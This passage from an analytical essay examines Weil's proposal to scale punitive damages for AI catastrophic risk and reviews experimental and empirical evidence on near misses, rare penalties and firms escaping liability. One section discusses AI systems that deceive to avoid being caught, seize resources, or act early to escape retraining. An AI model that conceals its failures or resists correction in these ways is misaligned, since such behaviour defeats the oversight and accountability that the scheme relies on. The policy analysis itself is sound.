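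Whether the jury divides by q makes a large difference at the example plant. If the smaller harm has a 10 per cent yearly chance without precautions, and the jury awards the catastrophe's yearly expected harm without dividing by q, the firm's expected charge is $100 million a year instead of $1 billion. The firm then spends about $35 million on care. If the chance is 1 per cent, it spends nothing on care.

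Weil's stated aim and his condition about the number of warning shots both make sense only if the award grows as the smaller harm becomes rarer, so he probably needs the reading with expected harm. Under that reading, the jury also has to estimate how likely the accident was before it happened. Witnesses can describe the damage but not this probability, and there may be little evidence about it if the accident is the first of its kind.

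### If there are too few smaller harms

Weil conceded that developers and their insurers may rationally take more risk than is good for society if they can be confident that cases for punitive damages are very unlikely to arise. He did not think there were strong reasons to expect such cases to be rare. He was less sure in the AXRP interview, where he said that he didn't know how the probabilities of small and large harms compared, and that some ways of failing might not be correlated with smaller harms. If evidence emerged that warning shots were unlikely, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as American regulators do for medicines.

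Cristian Trout, the insurance specialist, is more sceptical, and warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that harms correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find. The frequency condition supports his caution. The lack of a strong reason to think smaller harms are rare is no reason to think they are at least ten times as common as the catastrophe, let alone 80,000 times. The ratio also has to hold separately for each way a system can fail, because a precursor must share the catastrophe's causes.

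Weil's partial answer is that the scheme can work if developers merely expect the smaller harms. In the ideal case, developers prevent all of those harms and pay no damages. Filan replied that ten cases would still be better than one, because some victims will not sue and jury awards may vary widely. But the scheme will not deter a developer who believes that its system will either work or fail completely.

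#### Firms could prevent only the small harms

A firm that pays billions whenever a small accident occurs has a strong reason to prevent small accidents, but it may do so in ways that leave the large risk unchanged. Weil raised this failure mode himself in the interview and said it worried him.

If CT means expected harm, the formula offers some protection against firms that prevent only the smaller harm. Suppose the firm at the example plant cuts the yearly chance of the smaller harm from 10 per cent to 1 per cent without making the catastrophe less likely. Each award rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, so the expected charge remains $1 billion a year. Making the catastrophe less likely would have helped the firm more, because that lowers N and so reduces every award.

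But if the firm then cuts the chance of the smaller harm to 0.1 per cent, the award can't rise, because the firm has nothing more to lose. Its expected charge falls to $100 million a year, while the catastrophe remains just as likely. Hiding or preventing small accidents therefore saves the firm $900 million a year, far more than the $230 million that proper care would cost. The formula's protection ends at the same ratio, H/A, at which the award can no longer be collected. In the post, Weil acknowledges the extreme case, in which a developer that eliminates compensable harm altogether never pays punitive damages.

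Giving more weight to elasticity, as Weil recommends, helps a jury decide which accidents deserve a large award. It can't help where no accident reaches a jury, and a jury that does hear a case still has to know what causes the catastrophe. A jury that understood the Texas City refinery would have given falls and cut hands an elasticity near zero, but even BP's managers had misread the injury rate.

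#### A deceptive system might do no small harm

In the interview, Filan worried that a highly capable AI system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, leaving no intermediate harm for anyone to sue over. The clinical trial is a useful example for Weil because the system in it was dangerously deceptive but careless enough to be caught.

Weil answered that dangerous systems could still fail in limited ways. One might have goals limited to its immediate task, and so have no reason to avoid being caught once it had finished. Another might try to seize resources and be shut down after harming a few people. Some might act before they were strong enough because they expected their developers to retrain them and change their goals. He added that even if one system produced no smaller harms, a slightly different one probably would, so a developer that could not tell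 which it had built would still have a reason to be careful.

This last reply is the most useful to his scheme because it depends only on the developer's uncertainty, but it weakens as developers get better at predicting what their systems will do. For example, a blundering system might have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of a smaller harm, while a concealing system has a 1 per cent chance of the catastrophe and a 0.1 per cent chance of a smaller harm. The concealing system is ten times as likely to cause the catastrophe, but a developer with $100 billion would face an expected charge of only $100 million a year for it, compared with $1 billion for the blundering system. A developer that could tell the two apart would have an incentive to choose the more dangerous one.

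### What a jury would have to estimate

A jury cannot look up the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil expects each side to call experts, as in other technical cases, and points out that juries already put figures on pain and suffering. He also argues that every policy against catastrophic risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is. A regulator has to make that estimate before any system has failed and then decide what developers should do, whereas a jury only has to estimate the risk and can study an actual failure.

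Weil doesn't make clear how much a jury may infer from the failure. He argues that how the system fails will give new information about how risky it was to deploy. But in his post on the formula, he allows evaluators to use the accident only to decide which routes to catastrophe to examine. They may not raise their estimate of the probability because the accident happened, since the developer didn't know about it in advance. His interview suggests a way to reconcile these positions. The accident can be evidence of what the developer should have known, even though it can't count as something the developer knew. A jury that has just heard how a system deceived a hundred patients would find it hard to apply that distinction.

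Weil told AXRP that juries' estimates can be rough and noisy as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. This is right as long as the firm can pay even the highest awards. Suppose a firm has $100 billion, the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to set it at $5 billion or $15 billion. The firm expects to pay $10 billion. But if the correct award is $100 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $50 billion or $150 billion, the firm pays either $50 billion or its entire $100 billion, which averages $75 billion. Even unbiased juries therefore charge too little when the smaller harm is rare.

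The cost of systematic errors also depends on their direction. If every jury at the example plant underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, the $100 billion firm spends nothing on care, and society loses $670 million a year compared with the best outcome. If every jury overestimates the risk by a factor of ten and the smaller harm is common enough for the firm to be able to pay, the firm spends $460 million, which wastes about $140 million a year. It might also close a plant worth running.

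*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms, even when the injuries are familiar, which makes it uncertain how well the tort system prices the damage that companies do. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier tried to reduce juries' discretion with a proposal he called foom liability, after a nickname for an AI system that improves itself suddenly. Under his proposal, a jury would go through a checklist of features that could make an AI accident lead to human extinction, and punitive damages would rise by a fixed rule with each feature present. Weil finds the rule arbitrary and points out that many of the features are matters of degree, so juries would still need to use their judgment. He would welcome a better formula, and notes that a legislature could write one into a statute.

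Trout objects that punitive damages for correlated risks send developers an "oblique and noisy signal". Both the size and the irregular timing of the awards make the signal noisy. Even if the smaller harm has a 10 per cent chance of occurring each year, a manager who stays for five years has a 59 per cent chance of never seeing an award. Trout would prefer the government to cover the uninsurable losses and charge developers according to their risk. He expects this to cause less litigation and make it clearer which dangers developers must reduce.

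The scheme could also make developers less willing to study their own systems. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of tort liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, while society relies on them to discover those risks. Weil's version adds to the problem because N depends partly on what the developer knew. An internal test that found a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe would be the plaintiffs' best evidence for a $2 billion award. Weil's definition also counts what the developer should have known, so ignorance is not a complete defence, but if the developer never ran the test, plaintiffs would have to prove what it would have found.

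### What American law allows

Under current doctrine, courts can award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil describes recklessness as roughly a far worse form of negligence, and expects that plaintiffs in most AI cases won't be able to prove it. The requirement suits his purpose poorly because a firm that ignored a long series of precursors is easier to call reckless than one that never had any. Punitive damages are therefore available mainly where the firm already had warnings.

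The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits punitive damages. Courts have been reluctant to approve awards that are a high multiple of the compensatory damages, although Weil notes that some precedents support them. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. If the trial disaster had only a 10 per cent chance of happening and the jury adjusted for that, the multiple would be 2,000. The multiple has to be larger when the smaller harm is rarer, so the limit restricts the scheme most when that harm is rarest.

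Courts also have no precedent for basing punitive damages on injuries that never occurred. They normally award such damages where the defendant has done widespread harm and most victims will not sue. Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a defendant escapes liability. Weil's economic argument is similar, but courts have not adopted even their simpler principle. Weil suspects this is partly because many lawyers think punitive damages exist to express disapproval, which seems out of place when the defendant did nothing outrageous. He told AXRP that courts probably won't make the change he wants, though he thinks litigants should ask for it.

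A state legislature could abolish the malice requirement for AI alone or for all cases, whereas courts have no way to confine such a change to AI. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which might satisfy part of the due-process concern. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that would make developers of frontier AI strictly liable and let victims sue them directly. Strict liability would help the participants in Weil's trial recover their $10 million, but would not by itself charge the developer for the $2 billion of expected harm.

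This is still an academic proposal. Harvard (2026) advertised a talk in February 2026 at which Weil would present it together with strict liability and compulsory insurance. Ramakrishnan lists the underlying article as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027 under a new title.

### Charging for the risk itself

The frequency condition and the temptation to prevent only small harms both arise because Weil's charge applies only after an injury. If the law charged for the risk directly, the firm in the example would owe pH every year, which is $1 billion without precautions and $100 million with the best ones. A firm with $100 billion could pay either amount. It would spend the ideal $230 million on care however rare the smaller harms were, and it would gain nothing by preventing them.

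Adar and Perry's proposal to let people sue over an unreasonable risk would move the law in this direction. The moral argument for it is that liability shouldn't depend on luck. If two drivers speed past a school and only one hits a child, they have behaved equally badly, so a law that aims to influence behaviour has no reason to charge only one of them. The usual reply is that tort law exists to repair losses. On this view, a child who was nearly hit has lost nothing that money could restore, and the criminal law or a regulator should decide what the lucky driver deserves. That reply is persuasive about the purpose of compensation, but it is weaker against a charge meant to deter, especially for a catastrophe that might leave nobody to compensate.

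Private lawsuits would be an awkward way to collect such a charge. If the plant endangered a million neighbours equally, each would have a claim worth up to $1,000 a year. If it endangered 340 million people, each claim would be worth about $3, too little to sue over except in a class action. The law would also have to avoid charging twice for the same risk. A trillion-dollar firm that paid for the risk every year and still owed full damages after a disaster would spend $300 million on care, $70 million more than is useful.

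A tax avoids the problem of small claims. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* recommends risk-based taxes alongside liability and regulation to reduce risks to efficient levels. Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax, but he doubts that the idea would work for AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would not reward the developer of the safer one. He adds that if officials could accurately measure a system's risk before its release, they could simply decide whether to allow it.

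This objection shows that the smaller harm in Weil's scheme gives the court a failure to examine as well as an occasion to collect money. A tax doesn't require a victim, but the tax authority still has to estimate p, and without precursors it has only the evidence that was available to the firm.

The law could also charge for precursors that hurt nobody, such as Air Canada Flight 759. Suppose the example plant has one harmful precursor and 99 harmless ones for every catastrophe. Counting them all raises q from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent and lowers the award needed from $1 trillion to $10 billion, which the $100 billion firm can pay. But companies would have a reason to conceal harmless precursors, because reporting one would cost them $10 billion. Controllers and other crews could see the Air Canada jet over the taxiway, but a harmless failure inside a company's own systems may have no outside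 witness.

Trout comes close to this idea in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He would make developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for harm from events that cause or "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. Developers would still owe no damages for an event that did no harm, so the steady charge would come from the insurance he would require them to carry. They would pay premiums every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and the insurer would have to set the premium for a loss it had never seen.

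## Laboratory experiments on rare penalties and near misses

Punitive damages and insurance premiums change a plant's safety budget only if the people who set the budget respond to them as the economic model assumes. In that model, a 10 per cent yearly chance of paying $10 billion has the same effect as a 1 per cent yearly chance of paying $100 billion, because the decision-maker multiplies the amount by the probability. The model also assumes that a manager who hears about a precursor treats it as evidence of danger. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions in the laboratory, often with students playing for small sums.

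### Reading the odds and learning them from experience

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions*, had people choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. Without being told the odds, people had to learn from what each press paid or cost. They came to choose as if rare outcomes were rarer than they were. When people read the odds instead, they tend to give small probabilities too much weight.

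Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared choices made from stated odds with choices made from experience, using 100 students. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which loses slightly more on average (3.2 points). Among students who read the odds, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss. Other students were not told the odds but could press buttons to sample the outcomes as often as they liked before making one real choice. Of these, 28 per cent accepted the certain loss.

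Paying for a precaution is much like accepting the certain loss, so the students who learned from experience were, in effect, the ones who skimped on safety. Part of the reason is that they sampled so little. A typical student pressed about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button, and someone who samples a 10 per cent event seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing it. But small samples can't be the whole reason, because Barron and Erev's participants pressed the buttons hundreds of times, saw the rare outcomes repeatedly, and still gave them too little weight. They seem to have relied mostly on recent outcomes.

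The manager of a dangerous plant has both kinds of information. The manager reads a probability in an engineer's report, and on this evidence might even overweight it, but also experiences many uneventful years of running the plant.

### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Experiments on fines show how people behave when their own experience suggests something different from the stated penalty. In four studies with 816 participants, some students and some recruited online, experimenters repeatedly tempted people to break a rule. One policy combined frequent inspections with low fines, and the other combined rare inspections with high fines. The expected cost of a violation was the same under both.

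Frequent inspections with low fines prevented more violations than rare inspections with severe fines. This held even when the experimenters announced the size of the fine in advance, which should have made the rare, severe fines more effective. The difference was larger when inspections were rarer, and it disappeared when the probability of inspection was moderate. It was also larger among the people who broke the rule most often when there was no enforcement.

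Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose one policy catches 10 per cent of violations and fines each one caught $10, while another catches 1 per cent and fines each one caught $100. After fifty violations, someone under the first policy has less than a 1 per cent chance of never having been fined. Under the second, the chance is 61 per cent, so most people have learned from experience that breaking the rule carries no penalty.

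If managers behave like these participants, Weil's punitive damages would deter them better as a 10 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion award than as a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $100 billion one. The condition that smaller harms must be at least H/A times as common as the catastrophe would then be too lenient, because it ensures only that the firm can pay the award, not that managers give it full weight.

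Data on real drivers show a similar pattern. Economists compared drivers whose speed was just above the cut-off for a ticket with others just below it. Getting a ticket cut the rate of speeding by a third and the chance of another ticket by 70 per cent. The fine more than doubled at a second cut-off, but this had only a limited further effect. An earlier ticket didn't raise the fine for later ones, so the drivers who slowed down had presumably learned something about enforcement from being caught.

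People could in principle infer from a severe penalty that the authorities are serious about catching them. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested this in an experiment where some participants enforced a rule and others decided whether to break it. When the sanction had been chosen deliberately, enforcers set a higher chance of detection if the sanction was higher. Potential offenders didn't anticipate this, and their average estimate of that chance was essentially the same whatever the sanction. A legislature that raises the damages for a catastrophe may therefore do little to convince managers that they are likely to pay.

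Uncertainty about the size of a penalty may be less of a problem. In *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes* (2021), telling participants only the minimum fine for lying deterred them better than describing the whole range of possible fines. Trout objects that punitive damages would send developers a noisy signal, but this result suggests that unpredictability in the size of an award needn't weaken deterrence if everyone knows the award will be at least some substantial sum. The result doesn't address his point about irregular timing, which made rare fines ineffective.

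### Insurance against unlikely losses

People who buy insurance pay a small, certain amount to avoid a large, unlikely loss, so experimenters can use bids for insurance to measure how seriously people take a rare loss. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, found that when the chance of a loss was very small, people split between bidding nothing and bidding far more than the expected loss.

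An average would hide this split, which can seriously weaken deterrence. Suppose half the managers of trillion-dollar firms treat the example plant's risk as zero, and the other half believe it is ten times larger than it is. The first half spend nothing on care, even though the average estimate across all the managers is five times the true risk, and each of their plants costs society $1 billion a year. The second half spend $460 million per plant, and each of their plants costs society about $470 million. The average cost is $735 million, more than twice the $330 million that well-informed managers would achieve.

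Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) found a more reassuring result in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*. They suspected that the design of earlier experiments had distorted people's choices, so they held the expected loss and the insurer's markup constant and varied only whether the loss was likely and small or unlikely and large. Participants bought more insurance against the unlikely, large losses. They concluded that if people outside the laboratory buy too little insurance against catastrophes, the low probability is probably not the reason.

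*Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* also gives some support to the economic model. Its participants bought insurance online over several periods against a simulated hurricane. They knew the probability and size of the loss, and that neither would change. Of these participants, 63 per cent behaved consistently with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, but the 37 per cent who did not would still concern a regulator. The experiment also could not establish whether the 63 per cent were following some other rule that led to the same choices.

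All three experiments leave out part of the plant manager's problem. Laury and colleagues and *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* both stated the odds, and people tend to take rare events more seriously when they read the odds. Insurance also pays out for certain if the loss occurs, whereas a firm can buy an expensive valve and still have the disaster. Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, studied a situation closer to the manager's. In two experiments, he paid participants according to how well they learned to invest in protection against hurricanes, and, as his title indicates, they did not learn to do this well from experience.

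Outside the laboratory, many people go without protection. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* cites a federal estimate that only 17 per cent of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. Broad bracketing means considering many exposures to a risk together instead of one at a time. A house with a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year has a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once in thirty years, and a homeowner may find the thirty-year figure harder to ignore. Broad bracketing helps less with the example plant, where a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes only 3 per cent over thirty years.

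### Liability rules and limited assets

Few experimenters have tested liability itself. Angelova, Armantier, Attanasi and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, asked participants to act as firms that could invest in safety to make an environmental disaster less likely. The authorities could not observe the investment. The experimenters compared strict liability, negligence and no liability, and varied whether the firm could fully compensate its victims.

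Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both produced more investment than no liability. Participants whose firms could not pay in full invested about as much as those whose firms could. The model behind the experiment had predicted this, because limited assets weaken deterrence only if they are small enough to change the best decision. Suppose the example plant's owner could only choose between no precautions and a single package costing $230 million a year, which cuts the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The package is worth buying for any firm with more than about $256 billion in assets, so a firm with $300 billion and one with $1 trillion would both buy it. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a firm would do if a catastrophe caused harm worth ten or a hundred times its assets.

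Participants who faced no liability took far more care than the model predicted, so imposing liability helped much less than expected. These participants may simply have disliked harming other people. Managers may dislike it too, but unlike the participants, they face pressure from shareholders to keep costs as low as their competitors'.

### Why people relax after a near miss

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, who did much of the experimental work on precursors, found that harmless ones often make a danger less vivid. Such precursors may therefore fail to offset any tendency among managers to underweight rare penalties.

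Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. All participants read about the same decisions, but the mission ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss where luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. A company that judged its managers this way would promote careless managers who had avoided failure by luck.

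In further studies in the same article, participants ran a simulated vehicle, deciding on its operations each day using estimates of possible wheel damage. One version, described in Dillon and Tinsley's electronic supplement, gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

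ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes the researchers' next experiment, in which about 100 MBA students and other people interested in risk imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about past storms, another heard of a near miss the previous year, and the third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. The participants then decided whether to buy flood insurance. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the general public did less to protect themselves if they had experienced near misses.

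Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who heard of a harmless near miss protected themselves less than people who heard of no near miss or of one with conspicuous bad consequences. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general, which accounted for their weaker precautions, but it did not make them more willing to take risks. Dillon's *Close encounters*, a summary of this research, similarly attributes the effect to how dangerous people think the event would be, not to a revised estimate of its likelihood.

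Kirshner (2021), working outside the original research group, offers a different explanation in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*. He attributes the risky decisions to base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring general statistics in favour of details about the case at hand. He ran four studies to test whether the effect depends on how concretely people think, since concrete thinking gives those details more weight. For example, a manager who remembers exactly how the last leak was contained may trust that memory more than the failure rate for valves of that type.

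The 2015 finding about bad consequences suggests that a near miss in Weil's sense, which injures somebody, is less reassuring than one that causes no harm. If that carries over to companies, they would learn least from harmless precursors, which also give nobody a claim in tort.

### When relaxing is reasonable

Relaxing after a near miss can be reasonable or mistaken, depending on whether the person already knows how often a precursor turns into a disaster.

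Suppose an analyst knows that one precursor in fifty becomes a disaster. The analyst thinks a plant is equally likely to have a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If a precursor occurs in the next year, the odds become ten to one that the plant has the higher risk, and the analyst's estimate of the yearly risk rises from about 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 1,100. Safety professionals tend to reason this way.

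Another analyst sees a precursor every year but doesn't know whether one in five or one in 500 leads to disaster, and at first considers both rates equally likely. After ten harmless precursors, the probability that the rate is one in five has fallen to about 10 per cent, and the estimated chance that the next precursor becomes a disaster has fallen from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. This analyst has good reason to feel safer, and so may a worker who has seen the same alarm prove harmless for years.

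The second kind of reasoning goes wrong when people take it too far. After sixty harmless foam strikes, a shuttle engineer could confidently rule out a fatality rate of one strike in five. But if one strike in a hundred were fatal, sixty harmless strikes in a row would still occur 55 per cent of the time, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a crew is far too high to ignore.

Dillon and Tinsley doubted that their participants were reasoning like the second analyst, because people felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability. In the experiments, luck had also prevented the harm, so a good outcome was little evidence of how strong the safeguards were. Real managers rarely know how much luck contributed to a good outcome. The experiments therefore show that people can be reassured for bad reasons, but not how often a manager is wrong to relax after a real precursor.

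### Describing a near miss as luck

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risk. They take more precautions if they see it instead as a disaster that almost happened. A report on Air Canada Flight 759 could accurately stress either that the crew climbed away in time or that the jet came down to 60 feet with four airliners on the taxiway.

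The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Tinsley and colleagues counted only good outcomes that depended on chance as near misses, so their results don't necessarily apply when a well-designed safeguard stopped the accident. In that case a manager might reasonably conclude that the safeguard works.

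Describing a near miss as a narrow escape removes the false reassurance, but it may not do much more. In these experiments, people who heard such a description took precautions about as often as people who had heard of no near miss. Visible harm or a real fright might have a larger effect. But if even a well-described precursor has no more effect than this, people learn less from precursors than safety engineers hope, at least as individuals reading a short account.

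Organisations can influence how their staff interpret near misses. In three other studies, short messages about accountability, the importance of the project or the need to avoid risk led MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports similar evidence from NASA's records, where staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety and a project's importance. A company worried that claimants will obtain its reports has a reason to describe near misses in reassuring terms.

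### How far the results apply to firms

The near-miss experiments relied largely on written, hypothetical scenarios, and the evidence from real storms is less consistent. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that the unnecessary first evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate again.

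Laboratory probabilities are also much higher than those of the worst accidents. Participants typically face a rare event with a chance of 1 to 10 per cent and make all their decisions within an hour, while the example plant's risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and a manager may stay for five years. If people underweight an event they have experienced several times, the underweighting might be even greater for one they have never experienced. But they might also stop relying on experience when the stakes are enormous and ask for a proper calculation of the risk. An experiment in which participants can lose only a few dollars can't show which would happen.

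Most of the experiments tested people deciding alone, but companies have ways to correct their managers' instincts. A risk department can give the board a written probability, so that the board relies less on experience and more on a description of the risk. A lawyer can explain what a court might award, and an airline can require its staff to investigate every near miss, even one that frightened nobody. Dillon notes that researchers had not yet studied near misses in group decisions, where some members may remember an event as a narrow escape and others as a successful defence.

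There is little evidence that expertise alone solves the problem, since NASA staff and professional risk experts made the same errors as students. Trout expects such errors to be common in the AI industry, which is young and includes many start-ups funded by venture capital. He lists overconfidence, availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) and the winner's curse. The winner's curse can mislead an industry even if its firms' estimates are correct on average. If ten firms estimate the risk of the same project and one goes ahead, it will probably be the one with the most optimistic estimate.

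## How firms behave when they can escape the bill

A change in the law can expose a company to millions in damages or protect it from them, so the stakes are much larger than the few dollars a student can lose in an experiment. Economists treat some legal changes as natural experiments and compare the firms a new rule affected with similar firms it did not affect. Most of these studies test the theory's prediction that firms with limited assets take less care.

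### Moving the danger into a small company

In 1973 the large American company Allied Chemical handed its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic in the neighbourhood. The Environmental Protection Agency decided in 1975 that the plant had to be demolished, and fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. The firm, then worth $32, never paid (Alberini and Austin 1999, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*).

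Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied work that exposes people to substances causing disease many years later. The delay gives owners time to move the dangerous task into a small company that will have little money, or no longer exist, when the workers fall ill. Liability rules changed in the early 1970s, so Ringleb and Wiggins compared how many small firms entered hazardous sectors and other sectors between 1967 and 1980. They linked the new rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered hazardous sectors.

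Their main weakness is that they counted new firms without observing why anyone founded them. Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, so a large company might have contracted out dangerous work to avoid inspectors. A count of firms also doesn't show whether the work became more dangerous.

Alberini and Austin came closer to measuring the danger by studying toxic spills that firms reported to the EPA from 1987 to 1995. Over that period, the number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40, while the other states required proof of negligence. In a simple comparison, the states with strict liability had more spills. But states with serious spills were also more likely to adopt strict liability. After adjusting for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe, a result that depends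 on how well they modelled the states' choices. In a later version, they found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability but had not necessarily grown in number, which only partly supports Ringleb and Wiggins.

Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, points out that contracting out can also cost a company more than it saves, because a contractor with few assets takes too little care to prevent accidents. He applied this argument to the oil industry, where companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 increased their liability. An oil company has good reason to keep control of its tankers if it expects victims to be able to collect from it anyway. Allied's arrangement makes more sense for a company that expects only its contractor to be held liable.

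### Making Texas drillers insure

Texas had thousands of oil and gas producers around 2000, and most were tiny. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) reports that the bottom 60 per cent each had yearly revenue of about $250,000 or less. Plugging a well at the end of its life typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small producer could therefore pump a well until it ran dry, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug it.

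A law passed in June 2001 made this harder by requiring producers to buy a bond, a form of insurance that pays if the firm doesn't meet its environmental obligations. The requirement took effect when each firm renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already needed a bond with that of firms that didn't yet.

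Many small firms left the industry as soon as they had to insure. The table gives the percentage of firms that left in each year, counted from March.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

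One would expect this pattern if small firms had been relying on bankruptcy. Among the smallest 80 per cent of firms, those that stayed cut production by about 5 per cent on average. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. After the change, the number of unplugged wells that departing firms left to the state fell from about 16 a month to about three.

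Firms also seem to have operated more carefully. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) shows that the drop came from small drillers, while large ones hardly changed. Some of the drop occurred because the worst operators left, so the 23 per cent doesn't measure how much any given firm improved.

Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, are the closest thing to a disaster in the Texas data. The number of blowouts per working drilling rig fell by 69 per cent. But Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he couldn't tell whether the small drillers caused the fall. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51 per cent, and his standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 97 per cent. He also measured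 the change from when the law passed, several months before any firm had to comply, so some of the fall may have had another cause.

The Texas rule is the best evidence that making firms able to pay can make them safer. Boomhower, quoted in UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, calls such requirements "an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries". It helped that the harm was small enough to insure and that insurers could base a driller's premium partly on its safety record. Neither is true of a plant that might do a trillion dollars of damage and has never had an accident.

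Producers elsewhere can still escape the cost. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed sales of American oil and gas wells and found that low-earning wells were especially likely to go to low-earning firms. The sold wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. Insurance that covers only the current owner may therefore not be enough for damage that appears long after a sale.

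### Protecting parent companies

Large corporations can put dangerous plants in subsidiaries to limit their losses without going bankrupt themselves. Under American environmental law, the EPA can make a polluter clean up a toxic site even after the plant has closed. If the polluter is an insolvent subsidiary, the agency may try to recover the cleanup costs from its parent. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent was liable. Some held it liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to, while others generally required an abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud.

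In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's pollution just because it supervises the subsidiary in the ordinary way, but can be liable if it runs the polluting plant itself. This gave parents new protection in regions where courts had taken a broad view of their liability, but changed little elsewhere. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the two groups of regions and found that those whose parents gained protection increased toxic pollution of the ground by 5 to 9 per cent.

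As pollution rose, plants made 15 to 17 per cent fewer waste-reducing changes to their equipment and production processes, while output and employment showed no clear change. The ruling should not have affected plants without a parent company, and those plants did not pollute more. A regional boom or a change in local attitudes is therefore less likely to explain the result.

Akey and Appel also found that the increase was concentrated among financially weak subsidiaries, where the parent's liability matters most because it comes into play only when the subsidiary cannot pay. After the ruling, the likelihood that these subsidiaries had a high-risk credit score rose by 23 per cent relative to the average. Investors appear to have valued the new protection, since shares in the parents with the most affected plants outperformed those of less exposed parents by about 1 per cent after the Supreme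 Court heard the case.

The main weakness is that companies report their own emissions. The EPA can punish false reports, and an audit found that errors were small on average, but a company could still report differently when it has less to fear. Another weakness is that nearly 85 per cent of the records show no ground pollution, so the estimate might depend on how the researchers handled zeros. They got similar results using only plants and chemicals with some ground pollution before the ruling.

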